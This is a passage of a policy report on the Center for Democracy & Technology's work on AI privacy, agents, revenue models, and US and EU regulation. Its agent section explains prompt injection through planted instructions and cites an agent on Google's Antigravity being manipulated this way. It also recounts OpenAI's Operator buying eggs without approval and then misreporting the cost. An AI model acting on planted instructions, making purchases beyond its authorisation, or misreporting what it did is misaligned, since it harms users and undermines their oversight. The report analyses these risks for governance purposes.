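| A profile inferred from her behavior | Software supplies the profile with her request | Very little, since even its makers may struggle to interpret it |
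| The model itself, if the company trains on her chats | The model has absorbed patterns from them | Opt out beforehand, if the company allows it |

Sampson and Bogen wanted people to be able to see what information a system has about them and control how the system uses it. Their most important proposal was purpose limits. Under these limits, Dana could let the chatbot use her diagnosis to answer medical questions, but not to choose advertisements or help with a job application. They also discussed processing data on a user's own device and designing systems so that personal data doesn't leak from one setting into another.

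A purpose limit is harder to build than a delete button. A company can lock the diagnosis field in a hospital database, but a chat has no such field. "I'm not allowed to drive until October" reveals almost as much as the word "epilepsy", and software has to recognize this before it can protect the information. Strict limits can also make a product worse. If Dana asks for diving vacation ideas, she would probably want the chatbot to remember her epilepsy. ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026) makes a broader case for personalization, based on its benefits to consumers.

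User controls may not be enough, because nobody can manage settings well across dozens of services. *Data Minimization is Imperative for the Age of AI Agents* (Frischmann and Schneier, 2026) goes further, arguing that rules should limit how much data companies collect. If a company never stores Dana's diagnosis, it can't leak it, but she has to repeat it whenever it matters. The law often gives her little protection in the meantime. CDT's January 2026 newsletter, *The India AI Impact Summit, New AI Developments, and More*, notes that HIPAA, the main American medical privacy law, typically doesn't cover the new AI health tools.

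When the brief appeared, ChatGPT and Gemini already let people delete memories or turn off their chat history, so those controls were not a response to it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, introduced in January 2026, came closer to a purpose limit by keeping health conversations and their memories apart from other chats. This resembles the lab's proposal, but nothing public connects the two. At least one company moved the other way on training. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) criticized Anthropic's shift toward training on user interactions by default.

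### When the system acts

A chatbot that misuses Dana's diagnosis gives her a bad answer, but an agent could send it to someone else. *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (Joshi, 2025) uses the common definition of an agent as an AI system designed to plan and execute tasks for a user with increasing autonomy. A chatbot might suggest flights, while an agent would find the cheapest one, book it, enter the passenger's passport details and email the boarding pass.

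In April 2025, Joshi, a fellow at the lab, asked developers six questions about security, privacy, control, human-likeness, the infrastructure for governing agents, and responsibility for harm. A lab brief covered the same topics the following month, according to CDT's *What Can AI Do For You?* (2025).

The main security problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. Anthropic reported blocking 88% of such attempts in tests of an early agent that could operate a computer. But an attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a defense that stops one will often stop similar ones. Still, Joshi was right that a single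 percentage means little unless the developer also explains which attacks it tested and what failure rate is acceptable for a task such as banking.

Privacy is harder to protect with an agent because it needs access to several accounts to be useful. An agent that schedules meetings may read a user's email, calendar and messages, and could infer a medical condition from them. When booking a train, it might find a neurologist appointment in the user's calendar and ask the railway for assistance the user never requested. *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* (Hahn and Alva, 2026) described the more general danger that a system may access more than a task requires and act before the user understands what has happened.

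Joshi illustrated loss of control with a purchase by OpenAI's Operator. A user asked it to find a nearby store with the cheapest eggs. It bought a dozen without approval, for $31 in total, and then misreported the cost. OpenAI had said that Operator required confirmation from the user. Asking for approval at every step would prevent this but defeat the purpose of having an agent, so Joshi asked developers how they decide which actions need approval and how reliably the agent stops for it.

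She also asked who pays when something goes wrong. Many developers offer agents "as is", and some call them research previews but include them in expensive subscriptions. If Dana's agent gives her diagnosis to a stranger, the developer can blame her instructions, and she can blame the product. Some of the other questions have no obvious answer. For example, labels on agents' internet traffic would help websites detect fraud but might make it harder for people to stay anonymous.

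These recommendations are mostly demands for information, and a company could answer all of them without making its agent safer. The answers would still be useful, because once a developer has said which actions need approval, outsiders can test whether the agent waits for it.

Later events support the choice of risks. The Associated Press report *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how Matt Robb let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace and, within a day, received an alarming update involving a buyer he didn't know. The report presents his case as an example of an agent acting without its user's knowledge, and adds that people find it hard to withdraw an agent's access to their data. *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes another incident, in which hidden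 instructions manipulated an agent on Google's Antigravity platform into taking harmful actions. These cases show that the problems are real, but nobody knows how often they happen, partly because developers release too little information.

That lack has persisted. *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents*, published in AI Frontiers the same month as Joshi's questions, reported that fewer than 20% of agent developers had disclosed a formal safety policy. A later survey of 30 leading agents, the 2025 AI Agent Index, found that most developers still shared little about safety or evaluations, according to *Governance & Regulation*, a chapter of an online survey of the field. The newsletter *All Eyes on Agents* found CDT's six topics useful enough to turn them into questions for companies, but this doesn't show that any developer changed its practices. The lab also advises companies directly, and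 any influence it has that way may not be public.

### How revenue shapes the product

Better controls may conflict with how a company makes money. Bogen (2025), in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, warned that commercial incentives would give personalized assistants "an insatiable appetite for private data". CDT developed the argument in *Risky Business: Advanced AI Companies' Race for Revenue* (January 2026). The newsletter announcing the paper credits CDT without naming the lab. CDT said the paper considers how the market strategies and corporate structures of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI affect product features, safety, data collection and policy positions.

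Its clearest warning is about advertising. A company that sells ads earns more when people spend longer with its product and reveal more about themselves. Answering Dana's question in one message is good for her but leaves less room for ads, while flattering her might hold her attention for longer. Winecoff had already written in 2025 about overly appealing chatbots, including some that encourage reckless behavior.

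Sampson and Bogen thought it too optimistic to see subscriptions as safer because the user is the customer. They argued that a company that wants people to renew every month also has a reason to learn a lot about them and, in extreme cases, to make its product addictive. Services for businesses can also create conflicts, because the customer may be an employer whose interests differ from those of its staff. Commissions create a more direct conflict, since an agent that earns its developer a fee from one store may recommend that store even if another is cheaper. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* proposes a legal duty of loyalty to users for agents in sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, which would address this conflict more directly than disclosure.

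OpenAI now combines several of these models. PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today's Top AI Platforms* reports that ChatGPT shows ads to people on its free and $8-a-month plans but not on more expensive ones, and takes a commission on purchases made in a chat. Sampson and Bogen correctly predicted both ads and referral fees in May 2025. But the ads are labeled and appear below the answer, which is milder than the paid recommendations and product placement they also thought likely. Dana can see from the label that she is looking at an ad, but not whether her conversations helped to select it.

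There is no public sign that any of the five companies changed its business model because of the paper. Other analysts were making the same argument. *AI Eats Its Users*, from the consultancy Eurasia Group, predicted that in 2026 leading AI companies would repeat social media's mistakes. The paper is relevant to the dispute over CDT's independence because at least four of the five companies gave CDT money in 2024. If donations kept subjects off CDT's agenda, its donors' sources of revenue would probably be one of them.

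## Advice to governments in the United States and Europe

Because companies can ignore the lab's recommendations, CDT has also sought rules from governments, mostly through its leadership and its teams on privacy, civic technology and workers' rights. The lab contributes technical arguments and takes part in standards work.

### Congress and the White House to 2024

The day after the lab opened, CDT's president, Alexandra Reeve Givens, spoke at the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings at which senators consulted companies, researchers and advocates about possible legislation. In *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), she urged them to reject the idea that dealing with AI's harms holds back innovation. She gave the example of a small business owner who can't tell whether a hiring tool discriminates, and who would risk a lawsuit and the loss of good candidates by buying it.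 If she is right, rules would make cautious customers more willing to buy.

She made five requests, and Congress itself had done little about them by the end of 2024.

| What Givens asked Congress to do | Position at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Require audits or impact assessments, without letting companies certify themselves against vague standards | No federal law |
| Protect civil rights, privacy and data security | No comprehensive privacy law |
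| Write rules for particular high-risk uses, such as frontier models' biosecurity risks and deepfake fraud | No law on either example |
| Make the government's own use of AI a model for others | Binding rules for agencies, from the White House |
| Fund research and standards for testing AI and reducing its harms | A new AI Safety Institute, set up by the Commerce Department |

The executive branch did much of what Givens wanted on government use and testing, but her statement can hardly be the reason, because President Biden signed his executive order on AI six days later and Congress had already told the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write rules for agencies. CDT's longer campaign may have helped. Givens had testified at a Senate hearing that March (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-25*, 2023), and 87 public interest groups, including CDT, wrote to Congress a week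 before the forum. But the rules grew out of about a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics, and nobody can isolate CDT's part in it.

OMB issued the rules in March 2024 as a memo, M-24-10. Agencies had to identify the AI they used that could affect people's rights or safety, test it, assess its likely impact and monitor it. They had until December 1, 2024, to comply or stop using it. An agency that used software to flag benefit claims as fraudulent, for example, would have to check how it performed on actual claims as well as in the vendor's tests. Givens similarly argued that assessments should continue after a system is in use. The memo also affected vendors, which might lose a federal customer if they couldn't supply the necessary evidence.

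CDT had no such success on privacy. Two weeks after Givens spoke, Samir Jain, CDT's vice president of policy, said in a statement for another of the forums that privacy legislation was the most important step Congress could take to protect people's privacy in the context of AI (Jain, 2023).

The AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards. The lab itself did much of CDT's work advising the institute, through the institute's consortium and through Winecoff and Bogen's paper on measurement. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is hard to trace any particular federal test to the lab's advice, either before or after the change.

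### Models that anyone can download

In his order, Biden also asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, whether the government should restrict models with downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run, study and change the model on their own computers without the developer's permission.

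In comments filed for the whole organization in March 2024, CDT (2024) argued against broad regulation based on speculative risks. It expected open models to spread power, speed up innovation and make AI easier to examine. Its main evidence was the history of open-source software, which is in 96% of code bases. Researchers at Harvard Business School had estimated that firms would need to spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. Companies building on closed models also told CDT that frequent changes to those models made it harder to keep their products stable.

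One of its arguments concerned algorithmic monoculture, in which many organizations rely on the same system. If five employers use different hiring tools that each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same tool and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in ten. Open models make it easier to build alternatives, but they don't guarantee variety, because everyone might choose the same open model. CDT acknowledged a similar limit to its software analogy, noting that Google had used open-source products to strengthen its position.

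CDT asked the government to look at the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing technology. Restricting a model that explains how to make a poison achieves little if a library book explains it just as well. CDT also warned that restrictions on publishing models might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

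The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) argued for restriction. It recommended better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive, and keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The best reason for acting early is that a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them, and users can train away a model's refusals. Testing for marginal risk also has a weakness, because the baseline moves with each release. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the last, ten releases raise it by ten points, even though no single release looks alarming.

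In July 2024 NTIA advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for now. This was essentially what CDT wanted, though monitoring also addressed the Center for AI Policy's first recommendation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models.

CDT's influence on this outcome is uncertain. NTIA received 362 comments, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, which also credits Mozilla and CDT with drafting a joint letter for a coalition. Drafting a letter gives an organization more say than signing one. But the position also suited Meta, a large CDT donor that publishes its Llama models and could make its own case. Other CDT donors, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, kept their leading models closed.

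### Rules for agencies under Trump

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 and issued another memo on buying AI. Much of the substance survived, though the administration presented the memos as a fundamental change. Agencies still had to test important systems before using them, assess their impact and train the people overseeing them. They also kept their chief AI officers.

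Quinn Anex-Ries, who works on government technology at CDT, said in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* that the similarities between Biden's memo and the new one showed a growing consensus about good practice. He thought the new memo improved on Biden's by replacing separate categories for systems that affect safety and those that affect rights with a single "high-impact" category, which leaves agencies with only one decision to make. Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* also finds many points of agreement between the memos, even though the AI Action Plan described the new one as removing "onerous rules".

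The agreement has limits. IAPP notes that the new memos drop the earlier emphasis on algorithmic bias, one of CDT's main concerns. An agency could therefore follow the new rules closely and still pay less attention to discrimination than CDT wanted. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* adds that the list of high-impact uses no longer includes some election uses or copying a person's likeness without consent. Agencies also got until April 2026 to comply.

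Anex-Ries's larger doubt was whether the government would follow the memo in practice. In a statement reported in Washington Technology's *Industry awaits how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented* (2025), he said the memo kept the core requirements "on paper". He contrasted this with reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body created by Trump, was feeding sensitive data into AI systems. The government was allegedly also using AI to help decide which employees to keep.

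In 2026 the administration began to intervene in the release of frontier models. Just before June 4, according to ArcaMax, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models. In June the government also placed export controls on two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit a release to vetted partners, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Lawmakers from both parties questioned the legal basis, and policy experts warned against ad hoc executive action. Such interventions give the government leverage over companies without the published standards that Givens asked Congress for in 2023.

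### The fight over state AI laws

Because Congress passed so little AI legislation, states became the main source of AI regulation in the United States. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have stopped states and localities from enforcing AI laws for ten years. This preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) would have been unusual because Congress had no comprehensive AI law to replace the state laws.

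Supporters of preemption argue that a company shouldn't have to follow dozens of rulebooks. A conservative coalition made this case in Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), warning that fragmented rules threaten national security and competitiveness. The coalition supports a limited period of preemption while Congress develops a national framework. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

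CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, about 12%, became law. The number introduced therefore greatly overstates the burden on companies, but even a few conflicting definitions of a "high-risk" system can force a company to do the same work several times.

CDT replied that the moratorium would leave people with neither state nor federal protection. In its June newsletter, CDT (2025) said that no version of it was acceptable. CDT and more than 50 other groups argued in a letter that automated decisions are often biased against marginalized communities and that the moratorium might block state civil rights laws. CDT also argued that state protections help build the trust people need to adopt AI.

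A Senate version tied the moratorium to federal money for extending broadband. Eric Null, from CDT's privacy team, objected that states would have to choose between connecting their communities and protecting residents from AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The vote gave CDT what it wanted, but CDT was one of many opponents of the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organizations as politically different as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress. Republican senators were probably more worried about their own governors than about a civil liberties group in Washington. CDT contributed by helping to assemble the coalition letters, but the moratorium might well have failed without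 them.

In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, reviving a milder form of the condition the Senate had rejected. VanDruff and Gorecki (2025) point out in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* that the order did not itself preempt any state laws. CDT's *December U.S. Newsletter* (2025) repeats a staff member's comment that a president "cannot pre-empt state laws through an executive order, full stop", and that Congress should keep refusing to preempt them.

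On March 20, 2026, the administration published a legislative framework that urged Congress to adopt a federal rulebook but created no immediate obligations, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A coalition letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), welcomed the draft's support for standards and training but said Congress could pass those measures separately.

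The sponsors then narrowed the preemption. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would override state rules only on the catastrophic risks that the bill covers. According to Capitol Releases, it would leave states free to legislate on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft.

On November 19 Trahan went further and announced "floor preemption", which would let states add stronger protections to a federal minimum. If federal law required an audit every two years, a state could still require one every year, which a federal ceiling would prohibit. A floor would address much of CDT's 2025 objection, because states would lose only rules weaker than the federal ones. It would also preserve much of the patchwork of state rules that companies complain about. The sponsors had not released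 the full text by the end of November, and the effect depends heavily on who decides whether a state rule is stronger.

One group quoted in *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. CDT is not among the nine organizations quoted there praising the July bill, but that doesn't mean it opposed the bill.

A draft Senate bill, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. The bill is a harder choice for CDT than the 2025 moratorium was, because states would lose power in exchange for substantial federal regulation.

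### Colorado and California

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the state law closest to CDT's general approach. It covered AI used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers also had to assess their systems and tell people when the systems were in use. Matt Scherer, who worked on workers' rights at CDT, called the law a step in the right direction that legislators should strengthen rather than weaken.

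Colorado lawmakers mostly weakened the state's AI Act. They delayed it from February to June 2026, and Trump's December 2025 order singled it out by name. Before its main duties took effect, Senate Bill 26-189 replaced them with a narrower law focused on notice and explanation. Scherer had also argued for transparency, so the new law kept part of what CDT valued. But a rejected applicant gets the notice only after the decision, while the original duty of care might have led the employer to fix the software beforehand.

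California concentrated on frontier models. In March 2025 a working group of experts published a draft report on how the state should govern them, and in April CDT sent comments that relied heavily on the lab's research. CDT praised the draft for seeking evidence before harm occurs but asked for more detail on several points:

- Developers should explain how they decide that a model is safe enough to release, and how they would respond to serious problems, as well as listing their technical safeguards.
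- They should describe their tests fully enough for independent experts to repeat them, since a rating such as "medium risk" can't be checked.
- The state should encourage developers to give qualified outsiders access before release.
- Developers should also report at regular intervals, because many small updates can add up to a very different model.

The last proposal addresses cases where a company updates a model every month and no single update seems worth a new report. The model's documentation could then be a year out of date even if the company had reported on every major release. CDT also raised a difficulty with its own requests. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, so courts may strike down a disclosure law that is too broad.

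California passed a frontier transparency law, Senate Bill 53, that September. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, including their internal governance, and review that document at least once a year. They must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law matches CDT's advice on governance fairly well and its advice on regular reporting in part, but it gives outsiders much less detail about tests than CDT wanted. The working group's draft already favored transparency and incident reporting, so CDT was largely reinforcing choices that others had made.

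### Europe and the place of fundamental rights

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk. CDT Europe, the Brussels office, led CDT's work on the act. During negotiations, CDT said in a newsletter that it had pushed for the law to protect human rights "holistically".

The final text did so only in part. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers, must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Most private employers don't have this duty, even though the Act classifies hiring software as high-risk. They have to rely largely on the developer's own checks, which may not reveal how the software treats their own applicants.

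The next dispute was about general-purpose models. The Act requires developers of the most capable ones to assess "systemic" risks, which it defines to include harm to fundamental rights. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. CDT Europe objected when the experts drafting the code moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies only had to consider.

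The argument for the experts' choice is much the same as the argument for limiting audits to catastrophic risk. But the wording of the Act supported CDT Europe, and a developer's choices can put the same bias into thousands of products whose deployers can't see the training data.

The experts kept the narrower approach in the final code of July 2025. Every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also consider fundamental rights when it looks for other systemic risks, but it has considerable discretion in deciding whether there are any. CDT Europe thus kept rights in the process, but not as a mandatory subject of assessment.

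The timetable has since shifted in the same direction. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Those for high-risk systems were due a year later, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and lawmakers agreed to one in 2026. The rules for uses such as hiring and lending now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028. The duty to assess whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack therefore applies more than two years before the Act's main protections for job applicants.
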